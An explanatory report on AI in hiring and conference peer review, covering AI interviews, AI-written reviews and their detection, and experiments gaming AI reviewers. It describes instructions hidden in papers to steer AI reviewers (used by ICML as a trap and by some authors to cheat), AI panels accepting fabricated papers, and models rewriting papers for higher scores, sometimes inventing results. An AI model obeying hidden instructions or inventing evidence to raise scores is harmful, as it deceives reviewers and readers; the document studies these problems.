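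As the spread of θ grows, no rule does noticeably better than this one, but it improves only slightly on hiring by record alone. In one of Qian and Yu's worked examples, hiring by record alone produces a value of 1.375, and reports add about 0.01 divided by the spread of θ. With a spread of 10, reports add about 0.001, which is less than a tenth of one percent.

Setting the hurdle is difficult in practice because the employer must know the maximum polishing ability. If a new model lifts it from 10 to 12 and the employer leaves the hurdle at 13, people with x = 1 start to get in. AI companies release new models every few months, so an employer would have to keep retesting the hurdle against the best tool available. If polishing ability has no maximum, the leading term in the gain is zero.

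### Reports that cost a lot and change nothing

An employer can keep demanding reports after they have stopped affecting who gets hired. Suppose hidden quality x lies between 0 and 1, every applicant has a θ above 100, and ranking by record is already the best rule. The employer could still require the people it selects by record to submit a report of 100. All of them can, so the same people get the jobs. But an applicant with x = 0.5 and θ = 102 bears a cost of (99.5/102)², or about 0.95, which is nearly the whole value of the job.

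In the model, the employer would do just as well by asking for nothing, so this waste is avoidable. An employer can easily check for it by selecting applicants with their letters hidden, then selecting again from the same pool with the letters included. If the two lists match, dropping the letter would save applicants time without making the employer's selections worse.

### Whether good polishers are also good workers

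The theorem's result depends heavily on its assumption that θ is unrelated to x. Suppose people with x = 3 have θ = 10 and people with x = 0 have θ = 1. A hurdle of 5 then admits only the good applicants, and unequal polishing makes the report more informative. If the θ values are swapped, the same hurdle admits only the weak applicants. The employer can't solve this by preferring poor reports, because anyone can send one without effort.

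The evidence slightly favors the second case. On Freelancer.com, AI helped the least tailored proposals most, and Cowgill and colleagues found no overall advantage for experts in their ChatGPT experiment. Qian and Yu cite other research in which AI helped weaker writers most, but warn that this research doesn't directly test their assumption, which is about people with the same record.

These experiments measure how much AI adds, but θ is the ability a person ends up with. A tool that helps weak writers most may bring them level with everyone else. If many of them are good at the job, the spread of θ narrows and the hurdle works better than before. The worst case for an employer is a tool that gives a few people a large advantage for reasons unrelated to the work.

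### Polishing every résumé again

Cohen and colleagues tried to narrow the spread in résumé scores. They had language models improve the résumés of 50 people in the right occupation for a job and 50 in a different one, then scored them with an open-source program that compares a résumé's wording with the job advertisement's. When polished by the more expensive models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unqualified people's résumés scored about as well for a product manager's job as qualified people's unpolished ones. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral hardly helped. A second round of polishing changed the scores little, whichever model did it.

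That last result suggests a remedy called the two-ticket scheme. The employer has its own language model polish every résumé, scores the submitted and polished versions, and uses the higher score, so it doesn't need to know who used AI. Suppose the pass mark is 78, and one applicant's unaided résumé scores 70 while an equally good applicant's AI-polished one scores 80. After the employer's model polishes both, the first might score 80 and the second 81, so both applicants pass.

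They tested the scheme on 520 résumés from designers and project managers. The employer and half the applicants had GPT-4o, and the other half of the applicants had no language model. For the project manager job, the share of qualified people who passed rose from 11% to 14%, and the gap between the two halves shrank from 10 percentage points to 5. For the designer job, the share rose from 22% to 38%, and the gap shrank from 27 points to 1. When the disadvantaged half had GPT-4o-mini, which was free at the time, the gap was already small and the scheme changed it little.

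The pass rates are so low because the employer in this test tries to let no unqualified person through. The mathematical guarantees assume that the pass mark stays the same. That suits an employer who can interview everyone above the mark, but an employer with ten interview slots would have to raise the mark as more people reached it. Cohen and colleagues also assume that the models change the style of an application but not its facts, and they checked only a sample of the outputs for invented claims.

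The scheme is most useful where the choice of writing tool changes scores substantially. That choice had much less effect on AI evaluators that could also read a full CV, so showing the evaluator more of the record may bring some of the same benefit. Equal polish doesn't reveal ability that a résumé fails to show, so employers need a different kind of evidence to find it.

### A cheap test in the middle

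*Can Labor Markets Function in the Age of AI?* (Ashlagi and colleagues, 2026) studies a firm that turns away promising newcomers because evaluating applicants properly is expensive. According to Qian and Yu's summary, adding a relatively cheap assessment between the application and the full evaluation can give these newcomers a chance again.

An inexpensive test can make it worthwhile to interview newcomers. Suppose a full interview costs the employer 10 and reveals for certain whether an applicant is good. A good hire is worth 50, but only one newcomer in ten is good. Interviewing a newcomer therefore brings in 5 on average and costs 10, so the employer interviews none of them. Now add a test that costs 1, which 90% of good newcomers and 20% of the others pass. Of every 100 newcomers, 27 pass, and 9 of those are good. Interviewing someone who has passed brings in about 17 on average, which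 is more than the interview costs. Testing all 100 and interviewing the 27 who pass costs 370, and the nine good hires are worth 450.

The case for cheap tests fails if AI can take them. If everyone passes, newcomers are no better off than before, and the employer has paid for the tests. Qiu and colleagues, whose model predicts this outcome for routine tasks, conclude that employers should redesign tests to reward creative work. AI also speeds up learning, so in their model tests lose their value permanently only if AI improves faster than it helps people to improve. Employers could also forbid AI during the test. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) argues that such a ban may restore a signal's value, though a ban presumably needs supervision, which makes the test more expensive.

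Pal and Park (2026), in *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI*, work out how good a test has to be before it changes what applicants do. Their applicants are young researchers who either study a field deeply or use AI to produce papers without understanding it. Recruiters see the number of papers and the result of a test such as an interview. People who understand the field always pass, and people who don't are caught with probability τ. A job is worth W, and deep study costs a strong applicant δ more than the shortcut does. If recruiters hire only people with many papers who pass, the applicant compares

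W − δ (deep study) with (1 − τ) × W (the shortcut)

and studies deeply if τW is at least δ. If a job is worth 30 and deep study costs an extra 12, the test must catch at least 40% of those who bluff.

A good test is not always enough. If recruiters care enough about papers to hire for them alone, nobody has a reason to study and the test becomes irrelevant. Hiring can also get stuck when nobody studies deeply, because recruiters then assume that everyone who passes bluffed and got lucky, and they hire none of them. A researcher who did study would be rejected too, so everyone keeps taking the shortcut. To change this, recruiters have to start trusting the test before the applicants deserve that trust.

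Some academics have proposed changes along these lines. Pal and Park describe a summit of mathematicians that recommended giving less weight to a dissertation's text and more to in-person assessment. A group of computer scientists proposed reading at most three works per applicant and holding "chalk talks", in which a candidate explains technical work at a blackboard. The limit should weaken the incentive to produce many papers quickly, and chalk talks should raise τ.

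### Interviews conducted by AI

Applicants will find it harder to prepare for a conversation with a chatbot's help than to write a letter with it, but human interviewers are expensive. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested whether AI could conduct the interviews at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025 and randomly assigned 67,056 of them to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two.

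The AI interviewed applicants but did not evaluate them. It called them, told them it was an AI, and asked questions from the same guide that the human recruiters used. Applicants then took a standard language and reasoning test. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test result and decided whether to make an offer. The table compares the people assigned to each kind of interviewer.

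| Share of applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| **Received an offer** | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| **Started the job** | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| **Were still employed after a month** | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The recruiters had not expected this. In a survey, 48% predicted lower retention after AI interviews and only 13% predicted higher.

The additional offers after AI interviews do not seem to reflect lower standards, which should have produced less suitable hires and a smaller share of offers leading to a job. About 68% of offers after AI interviews led to someone starting work, compared with 65% after human ones. Once people had started, about 82% in both groups lasted a month, so retention improved because more people started, rather than because starters stayed longer. In the later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity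 of the people hired.

They attribute the result to better information. AI interviews covered an average of 6.8 of the 14 possible topics, compared with 5.5 in human interviews. Half of the AI interviews covered ten or more topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Human recruiters ended many more interviews early because an applicant did not meet some requirement. Interviews with AI also had more back-and-forth, and applicants used a richer vocabulary, both of which were associated with offers in the human interviews.

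Two details make this explanation less certain. First, recruiters judged their own interviews after conducting them, but judged the AI's interviews from recordings and transcripts. Some of the effect may come from separating interviewing from judging, which an employer could do without AI. Second, recruiters gave the AI's interviews higher scores but put less weight on those scores, and more on the language test, when deciding, so they did not treat the AI's interviews as more informative.

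The setting was also favourable. The interviews lasted 10 to 20 minutes, the jobs were entry-level, and English conversation was part of the work. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, warns that a fluent AI conversation can reward a communication style unrelated to job performance. That is less of a risk when hiring call-centre staff than when hiring accountants. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the experiment ended.

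Applicants did not seem to mind the AI much. They accepted offers at similar rates after AI and human interviews, and were about as willing to recommend the firm. After AI interviews, 3.3% reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% after human ones. However, only 14% of the people invited to the survey completed it. In 5% of the AI interviews the applicant refused to keep talking to a machine, and in 7% the system failed.

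When applicants could choose between an AI interviewer and a person, 78% chose the AI, and they had lower test scores on average than those who asked for a person. The choice is therefore a signal to employers, an idea Jabarian and Reshidi develop in *Choice as Signal* and Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes for general readers. An employer who notices the pattern could hold choosing the AI against an applicant. This would hurt nervous applicants who thought the option was harmless, and once they realised this, they might start asking for a person too.

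### Making it harder to apply

Employers have been reacting to AI-written applications for more than three years. Cui and colleagues found that employers on Freelancer.com responded in the first month after the site released its writing tool. Since then, the number of applications has become as much of a problem as their polish. Fortune (2025) reported that applications through LinkedIn had risen by more than 45% in a year, partly because of AI, and that three in four American jobseekers used AI to polish their applications.

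Some recruiters now want to discourage applicants. Ophir Samson, who leads work on voice AI at the hiring-software company Greenhouse, told WIRED that recruiters used to ask for a "seamless experience" and got 2,000 applicants in 24 hours. They now tell him that "friction is good", according to SocialTalent's *More Friction Won't Fix Recruiting's Real Problem*, which quotes the interview. SocialTalent sells training to recruiters and offers its own solution, but it reasonably objects that having fewer applicants makes them easier to handle without making them any better.

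Under Spence's condition, an obstacle improves the applicant pool only if it puts off weak applicants more than strong ones. An AI interview can do the reverse. *Better Together* (2025) found that 75% of applicants dropped out when they had to complete a 30 to 40 minute AI interview to apply. It also describes an experiment on technology jobs in which a recorded interview scored by AI cut the share of people who continued their applications by about 53%. The most qualified applicants and women were the most likely to leave. Good applicants tend to have other options, so they may be less willing to spend half an hour on an AI interview.

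Few applicants in the Philippine experiment refused the AI interview, probably because it replaced an interview they would have had anyway. An employer who adds an AI interview as an extra first step should therefore check who drops out as well as who passes.

The obvious next step for applicants is to use AI during the interview. A telephone interviewer can't see whether someone is reading answers from a screen, and Jabarian and Henkel say a voice agent must be able to cope with applicants who read from a script. If many applicants do this and employers respond with supervised interviews in person, the sequence would meet the definition of an arms race. So far the clearest evidence covers only the first two steps, in which applicants use AI to write applications and employers give those applications less weight.

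Meanwhile, much of the burden falls on applicants. Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026) describes jobseekers who talk to robots, receive rejections from AI and compete with large numbers of other applicants for jobs that may not exist. Gorick Ng, a career adviser at Harvard, calls the resulting mood "systemic cynicism". This is a journalist's account, not a measurement, but such cynicism could make the problem worse, because applicants who assume that nobody will read their letters have little reason to write them carefully.

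### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Suppliers must manage known risks, check data quality, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers who use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them and tell applicants that AI is involved. In many cases, a rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain AI's role in the decision.

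These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them. The duties for hiring systems now begin on December 2, 2027, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Human review can at least make rejection easier to accept. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two studies by Zhou and colleagues (2026) in which applicants viewed an organisation more favourably if a human manager reviewed a rejection by AI. To correct mistakes as well, reviewers would need to read a random sample of rejected applications, not only the shortlist.

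## Papers and reviews written by AI at research conferences

Some machine-learning conferences publish both the papers they receive and the scores reviewers give them, so they are a good place to study what happens in practice when AI writes and judges submissions. Employers seldom publish job applications or the scores they give them. Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. Usually three or four other researchers score each paper and write comments. A senior researcher called an area chair then weighs these reviews and recommends accepting or rejecting the paper.

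Reviewers have good reason to want help. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI, a large AI conference, received more than 30,000 papers for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as for 2025, and needed over 28,000 people to assess them.

### What a detector found at ICLR

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) keeps its papers and reviews online, even for papers it rejects. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, checked the papers and reviews for the 2026 meeting with a detector that Emi's company, Pangram, sells. It classified 15,899 of about 75,800 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half. AI was less common in the papers, 9% of which were more than half AI-generated.

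Pangram rarely labels a purely human review as AI-generated. Emi ran it on reviews from ICLR 2022, written before ChatGPT, and it labelled none of them fully AI-generated. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja et al., 2026) independently tested it on reviews from 2017 and earlier and also found no false alarms.

Many reviewers write a draft and have a model polish it, or note their main points and have a model turn them into prose. Saha and colleagues had models do both with old human reviews. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI, but 92.6% of those expanded from main points.

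Careful polishing can't explain much of the 21%. Even if every ICLR reviewer had done it, Pangram would have labelled only about 2,350 of the 75,800 reviews (3.1%) as AI. When looser instructions let the model add its own content, Pangram labelled around 20% of polished reviews as AI. This kind of polishing would explain most of the total only if nearly every reviewer had done it, but Pangram found no AI at all in almost half the reviews. Reviews expanded from notes could explain much more, but nobody knows how common they are. The 21% is therefore better evidence of how often AI wrote the text of a review than of how often it judged the paper.

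The detector also misses some AI reviews. After Saha and colleagues ran AI reviews through a commercial tool for disguising AI text, Pangram labelled only 44.6% of them as AI and most of the rest as mixed.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) checked the labels another way, using 58 ICLR reviews that authors had publicly said were AI-generated. Pangram had labelled 50 of them as fully AI-generated. This is some evidence that the labels are accurate, but Pangram had put its results online, so some authors may have looked up the label before complaining.

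ICLR lets reviewers use language models if they disclose it and take responsibility for the result, so a fully AI-generated review does not automatically break the rules. But Emi argues that having a model write the whole review may violate the conference's code of ethics, because the reviewer presents the model's output as their own opinion.

It is hard to say how fast the practice has grown, because researchers have measured different things. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimated that models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four conferences soon after ChatGPT's release. Emi's figure is a share of reviews, not of text. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) used one method for several years of ICLR and found that AI use in reviews almost doubled in a year. At ICLR 2025, 26.65%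 of reviews and 3.31% of papers exceeded its threshold of 15% AI text.

Some kinds of paper now contain much more AI text. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, ran Pangram on the 969 submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Pangram gave 273 of them a score of 100%, meaning that every passage it examined seemed to contain AI text, though AI may not have written every word. Saha and colleagues report that NeurIPS rejected 178 submissions for substantial AI use before reviewers saw them.

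### How ICML caught reviewers who broke a promise

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) did not rely on a detector of this kind. It had two policies on reviewers' use of language models for its 2026 meeting. Policy A bans the models at every stage of reviewing, apart from incidental uses such as spelling checkers, according to ICML's *LLM Policy*. Policy B lets reviewers use them to help understand a paper and polish a review. The organisers did not assign Policy A to anyone who had strongly preferred Policy B.

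The organisers then hid instructions in the PDF of every paper, according to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). A person reading the page could not see the instructions, but a language model given the file would read them. They told the model to include in its review two phrases that the organisers had drawn at random from a list of 170,000. Any given pair had less than a one in ten billion chance of being chosen for a paper, so a review with both phrases was very unlikely to contain them by accident.

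The method caught 795 reviews by 506 people, all of whom had agreed not to use a model. A person checked every case, partly to make sure the reviewer wasn't just reporting the hidden text. The organisers estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

The method could easily miss violations. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time, but not always. A reviewer could also remove the instructions or rewrite the model's text, and the method was publicly known for almost the entire review period. Agarwal and colleagues say it may catch only the most careless users, who upload the paper and paste in what comes back. The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference, but only people under Policy A could be caught, so the percentage of reviews caught under that policy must have been higher.

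ICML requires some authors to review other papers in return for having their own considered. Of the 506 people it caught, 398 were reviewing under this requirement, and the conference rejected the 497 papers of their own that were tied to it. It also deleted the offending reviews, so some area chairs had to look for replacements at short notice. The rejections hurt co-authors who may have had nothing to do with the reviews.

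Hidden phrases can enforce a complete ban, at least against careless reviewers. They are less useful under Policy B, which allows a reviewer to upload the paper to understand it. Detectors are no better, because they can't reliably distinguish a polished review from a generated one. Saha and colleagues point out that a 3% error rate at a conference with 75,000 reviews would mean 2,250 false accusations if all the reviews were polished rather than generated.

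This comes closer to an arms race than anything documented in hiring. Reviewers began using language models, conferences restricted them, some reviewers used them anyway, and ICML set a trap with hidden text. The next step would be for reviewers to remove that text. Some may have done so already, but the trap would not detect that.

### How well AI reviews predict acceptance

A review helps an area chair if its score separates better papers from worse ones. Baumann and colleagues tested this by comparing ICLR 2026 scores with the final decisions, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half.

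For example, suppose two accepted papers scored 8 and 5, and two rejected ones scored 6 and 3. There are four ways to pair an accepted paper with a rejected one. The accepted paper has the higher score in three of them, the exception being the pair that scored 5 and 6. The AUC is therefore 3/4, or 0.75. Scores that ranked every accepted paper above every rejected one would have an AUC of 1, and random scores would have 0.5.

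For each paper, Baumann and colleagues averaged the scores from fully AI-generated reviews and, separately, the scores from all other reviews. They used Pangram's labels to sort the reviews, so the "human" reviews include some that a model helped with.

| Papers compared | Human reviews | AI reviews | All reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At least one review of each kind (8,015 papers)** | 0.822 | 0.710 | 0.884 |
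| **At least two of each kind (1,850 papers)** | 0.798 | 0.751 | 0.879 |

Human scores predict the decision better in both rows, but this is not an entirely fair test of how well each kind of reviewer recognises a good paper. The area chairs read both the human and the AI reviews before deciding, so the scores partly caused the decisions they predict. But an area chair who suspected that a model had written a review may have ignored it, and its score would then predict the decision poorly even if it was a sensible judgment of the paper.

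The number of reviews also matters. ICLR papers had about four reviews each, and only a fifth of all reviews were fully AI-generated, so a paper in the first row would typically have one AI review and two or three human ones. Averaging several scores cancels out some of the noise. Requiring at least two reviews of each kind makes the comparison fairer, and the gap falls from 0.112 to 0.047. The remaining gap is too large to be explained by chance, though these 1,850 papers may differ from the others in other ways.

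It is also unclear whose judgment the AI reviews contain. Pangram can detect that a model wrote the text, but a person entered the score. Some reviewers may have chosen the score themselves and used the model only to write the prose. Emi thinks many let the model judge the paper too, because scores rise with the amount of AI in a review. But that would also happen if lenient or hurried reviewers were more likely to use AI.

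A better test would use AI scores that had no influence on the decision. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) did this on a small scale with 100 papers from ICLR 2025, half of them accepted. Its reviewing system, built on DeepSeek-R1, predicted the right decision for 73.7% of the papers, where guessing would get 50%. But the sample included only papers that human reviewers had scored 1–4 or 6–9, so it left out the borderline cases where area chairs most need help.

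Even a perfect prediction of acceptance would show only that AI agrees with the conference's decisions, which are not very consistent. In 2021 NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same sample of papers. According to Baumann and colleagues, other reviewers would have reached a different decision on roughly half the accepted papers. They also cite an analysis of an earlier NeurIPS experiment, which found that reviewers' scores for accepted papers did not correlate with later citations.

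This noise also affects how to interpret a comparison of AI and human reviews. Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 ICLR papers and compared their scores with those of the real reviewers. The correlation between an AI score and a human score was only 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between two human reviewers of the same paper was no higher, at 0.14, though Baumann and colleagues present the low AI figure as a weakness of AI reviewers. GPT-5.1's correlation with the human scores was 0.26, slightly higher than the correlation between humans. With only 60 papers, these differences may well be due to chance.

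The models gave much higher scores than people did. GPT-5.1 averaged 7.3 out of 10 and Claude 6.1, while the human reviewers averaged 4.3. An area chair could correct for this if every review came from the same model with the same prompt, but when reviewers secretly use different models, a paper's average score depends partly on how many of its reviewers used one.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

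The scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude had a correlation of 0.49, far higher than the correlation between two human reviewers' scores. Baumann and colleagues fear that this agreement mostly reflects shared biases, because models learn from similar data, but the models could also agree because both are accurate.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan named the general problem algorithmic monoculture in 2021. When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm decides better than each of them did alone.

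Suppose three human reviewers each misjudge 30% of papers, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote goes wrong only when at least two of them misjudge the same paper:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%

If the reviewers are replaced with three copies of a model, and every copy misjudges the same 25% of papers, a majority vote is also wrong 25% of the time. The panel is then less accurate than before, even though each reviewer is more accurate.

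Resubmission widens the difference. If these error rates apply to good papers, two conferences with different human panels would both reject a good paper about 4.7% of the time (21.6% of 21.6%). Two conferences using the same model would both reject it 25% of the time.

Real models don't agree this closely, so the example exaggerates the danger. With a correlation of 0.49, one model can still correct many of another's mistakes. The example also depends on human mistakes being unrelated, but people in the same field often share fashions and prejudices. Baumann and colleagues present the lower AUC of AI reviews as a practical cost of monoculture, but the AUC would also be lower if AI reviewers were individually less accurate. To separate these explanations, we would need to know which judgments were mistakes, and there is no agreed measure of a paper's quality.

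The researchers have more direct evidence that AI reviews repeat one another. They used a program to turn each review into a list of numbers, with similar lists for reviews that had similar content and wording, and measured how close the lists were. The reviews that GPT-5.1 and Claude wrote of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for human reviews. The difference was larger in the sections on weaknesses and questions (0.835 against 0.658), so it didn't come only from reviewers summarising the same paper.

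The models also wrote similar reviews for different papers. GPT-5.1's reviews of different papers had a similarity of 0.646, compared with 0.470 for human reviews. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in 21.7% of Claude's reviews. Such a question would suit almost any paper, so it gives an author little help.

Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that much of this probably came from using one fixed prompt. Among the real ICLR reviews, where people used whatever models and prompts they liked, the similarity across papers was 0.486 for fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest. Comparing only reviews of similar length narrowed the gap further. So reviewers using AI in their own ways have made reviews only slightly more alike. A conference using one official system for every paper would be closer to the 60-paper experiment.

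### An official AI review for every paper

AAAI tried AI reviewing for its 2026 meeting. Each of the 22,977 papers in the full review stage got one clearly labelled AI review in addition to its usual human reviews. The system examined a paper in five steps, covering its story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for earlier work, and it criticised and revised its own draft. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with free credits.

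AAAI's AI gave no score or recommendation, so it did not select the papers. But area chairs and reviewers could read its comments before deciding, and authors could reply to them.

Biswas and colleagues, who ran the pilot, then asked authors and committee members to rate individual reviews on nine aspects, using a scale from −2 to 2, and received 5,834 responses. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six aspects, with the largest leads in finding technical errors (0.67 points), raising points people had not considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54). They were rated worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors of their own (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

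These ratings may overstate the quality of the AI reviews. Responding was voluntary, and over half the responses came from authors, who liked the AI reviews more than committee members did. Unlike the AI reviews, human reviews also came with a score that could get the paper rejected, and authors may find criticism easier to appreciate without one. Rejection alone doesn't explain the result, since authors found the AI reviews more thorough whether their papers were accepted or rejected.

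The committee members' answers are more useful for judging whether AI could help with selection. About 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, but 49% said it had missed points that a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. In written comments, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was weak judgment of a paper's novelty and importance. A selective conference needs that judgment most, because it has to reject many papers that have no serious errors.

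Biswas and colleagues also had a model insert 783 errors into published papers. The full system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt to the same kind of model. This suggests that a carefully built system is much better at finding errors than a hurried reviewer's single prompt to a chatbot. But a model made the errors, and another model decided whether the reviews had found them, so the result may not carry over to the mistakes that researchers make. The test also didn't count false alarms.

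The pilot and the ICLR results are compatible, because AI can criticize papers helpfully without being good at ranking them. Baumann and colleagues themselves cite the pilot to support their case against handing reviews over to AI.

Two experiments from 2026 should give better evidence on reviewers who work with AI. NeurIPS randomly assigns each paper that a volunteer reviews to one of three conditions: no AI, a language model with little guidance, or a model with structured guidance. Area chairs then rate the reviews without knowing which condition produced them, so a label can't influence their ratings. Baumann and colleagues report that at EMNLP, a conference on language technology, authors see AI reviews only after they have replied to the human ones, and the AI reviews play no part in the decision. The study will compare how useful and accurate the reviews from different AI tools are,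 according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026). No results from either experiment appear to have been published by early December 2026.

### When the paper and the review both involve AI

Real conferences already contain some closed loops, or at least partial ones. Sharma and colleagues looked for them in more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They counted a text as AI-assisted if they estimated that a model had written more than 15% of it. The table gives average scores at ICLR in 2024 and 2025.

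| | Review without AI | Review with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Paper without AI** | 5.12 | 5.37 |
| **Paper with AI** | 4.15 | 4.78 |

Reviewers who used AI scored AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than other reviewers did, and scored the remaining papers 0.25 points higher. The difference between these increases disappeared once Sharma and colleagues took the quality of the papers into account, although it looks like the preference for AI text that Laurito and colleagues found with product descriptions.

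Suppose AI-assisted reviewers add one point to every weak paper and nothing to strong ones, whether or not AI helped write them. If eight in ten AI-assisted papers are weak and only four in ten of the others are, AI-assisted papers gain 0.8 points on average and the others gain 0.4. The reviewers would appear to favour AI writing, even though they are only being lenient to weak papers.

This leniency still makes selection worse, because it moves weak papers' scores closer to those of strong ones. Sharma and colleagues also had models write reviews without human help and found severe score compression, meaning the scores fell in a range too narrow to separate submissions. Reviewers who used AI but stayed involved were much less lenient, apparently because they still did some of the judging themselves.

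Li and colleagues simulated a conference using 100 human-written papers from ICLR and 100 papers that DeepSeek models wrote on the same topics. DeepSeek-R1 played three reviewers, the authors who replied to them, and an area chair. The conference accepted papers with an average score of at least 6.

Of the AI papers, 78% were accepted, compared with 49% of the human ones. The average scores were close, but the AI papers' average of 6.21 was above the cut-off and the human papers' average of 5.94 was below it.

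Li and colleagues had the model predict the results of the AI papers' experiments and write them up, because running real experiments would have taken too long. The AI reviewers therefore accepted 78 papers whose experiments had never taken place. Human reviewers might have missed the problem too, since they also usually take reported results on trust. Invented results can be as tidy as the writer likes, which may have helped the AI papers as much as their prose did.

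Leniency toward weak papers can't fully explain the result, because it could bring AI papers up to the level of human ones but not above it. Li and colleagues attribute the rest to a preference for AI writing, and found that AI reviewers also gave lower scores to human papers whose abstracts focused on subjects such as risk and bias. The AI papers also did better than the human ones when GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 were the reviewers, so the result is not simply due to DeepSeek preferring its own work.

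Human judges compared 15 pairs of papers, each with one human-written and one AI-written paper on the same topic, to test whether people shared the AI reviewers' preference for AI-written papers. The judges preferred the human paper 56.7% of the time and the AI paper 33.3%. The AI reviewers had favoured the AI paper most strongly in these 15 pairs, so these were where they were most likely to be wrong. People might have agreed with them more often on the other 85 pairs. Still, the comparison shows that people did not share some of the AI reviewers' strongest preferences.

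At Agents4Science, a conference held online in October 2025, AI systems had to be the lead authors and wrote the first reviews, while people served as co-authors and co-reviewers. The organisers found an average correlation of 0.48 between AI reviewers, according to Baumann and colleagues, who found almost the same correlation using a version of the conference's reviewing prompt. The conference had no matching set of human-written papers, so its scores can't show whether AI reviewers favour AI authors.

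The Japanese company Sakana AI tested AI-written papers on human reviewers instead. In 2025, with the organisers' agreement, it sent a workshop at ICLR three papers by its system The AI Scientist-v2, which had also run the experiments. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI, but not which ones. They scored one of the three highly enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it as agreed. Because the reviewers were human, a model's bias toward AI prose can't explain that score. But workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference does, and Sakana's staff had chosen which three papers to send.

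## Rewriting papers to raise AI review scores

In the simulated conference, DeepSeek models wrote half of the papers themselves. Most authors, though, have done real research and only want a model to rewrite the paper so that reviewers rate it higher. If the reviewers are models too, an author can test the new version on one of them before submitting it.

Three experiments from 2026 test how much rewriting a paper raises its AI review scores. People wrote the original papers, AI models rewrote and reviewed them, and no conference based a decision on the results.

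Some authors have cheated more crudely by hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, which most conferences forbid, as Baumann and colleagues note. Others could invent experiments. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that a panel of three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) accepted up to 82% of such fabricated papers, depending on the style of deception, even though the models often flagged concerns about the papers' integrity. Rewriting is harder to police because conferences generally let authors use language models to improve their prose.

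### A rewrite for 25 cents

Baumann and colleagues reused the 60 ICLR papers from their comparison of AI and human reviews, and had a model review each one. A second model then used the review to rewrite the paper's whole text to get a higher score. It had to keep the figures and tables and stay close to the original length. The reviewing model then scored the new version. The process, which Baumann and colleagues call "paper laundering", needs no human help and costs about 25 cents a paper.

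Baumann and colleagues tried 24 combinations of four sets of instructions, two writers (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewers (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and every reviewer raised more scores than it lowered. GPT-5.4 was the more effective writer. The two GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which the researchers consider consistent with self-preference. But Claude did not rewrite any papers, so the GPT models may raise scores more readily no matter which model does the rewriting.

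The researchers read five of the papers that had gained at least a point to see what the writing models had changed. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts and longer accounts of the paper's contributions. But one paper had a new section of invented accuracy figures, and another had a new theorem that the original work did not support. Five papers are too few to show how common such inventions were, and these were among the most successful rewrites. Still, part of the 0.45 may come from false evidence, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of presentation.

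The rewritten papers also resembled one another more. Baumann and colleagues compared abstracts and introductions using the same kind of similarity measure they had used for reviews, and found that the average similarity between papers rose modestly, from 0.497 to 0.529. Papers might converge less if authors used a wider range of models.

### What half a point can do

Suppose a conference accepts every paper with an average score of at least 6, and all its reviewers are models. A gain of 0.45 gets a paper with a score of 5.6 accepted, but doesn't change the decision on a paper with a score of 4 or 7. If 20 of every 100 papers have scores spread evenly between 5 and 6, the gain gets about nine of them accepted.

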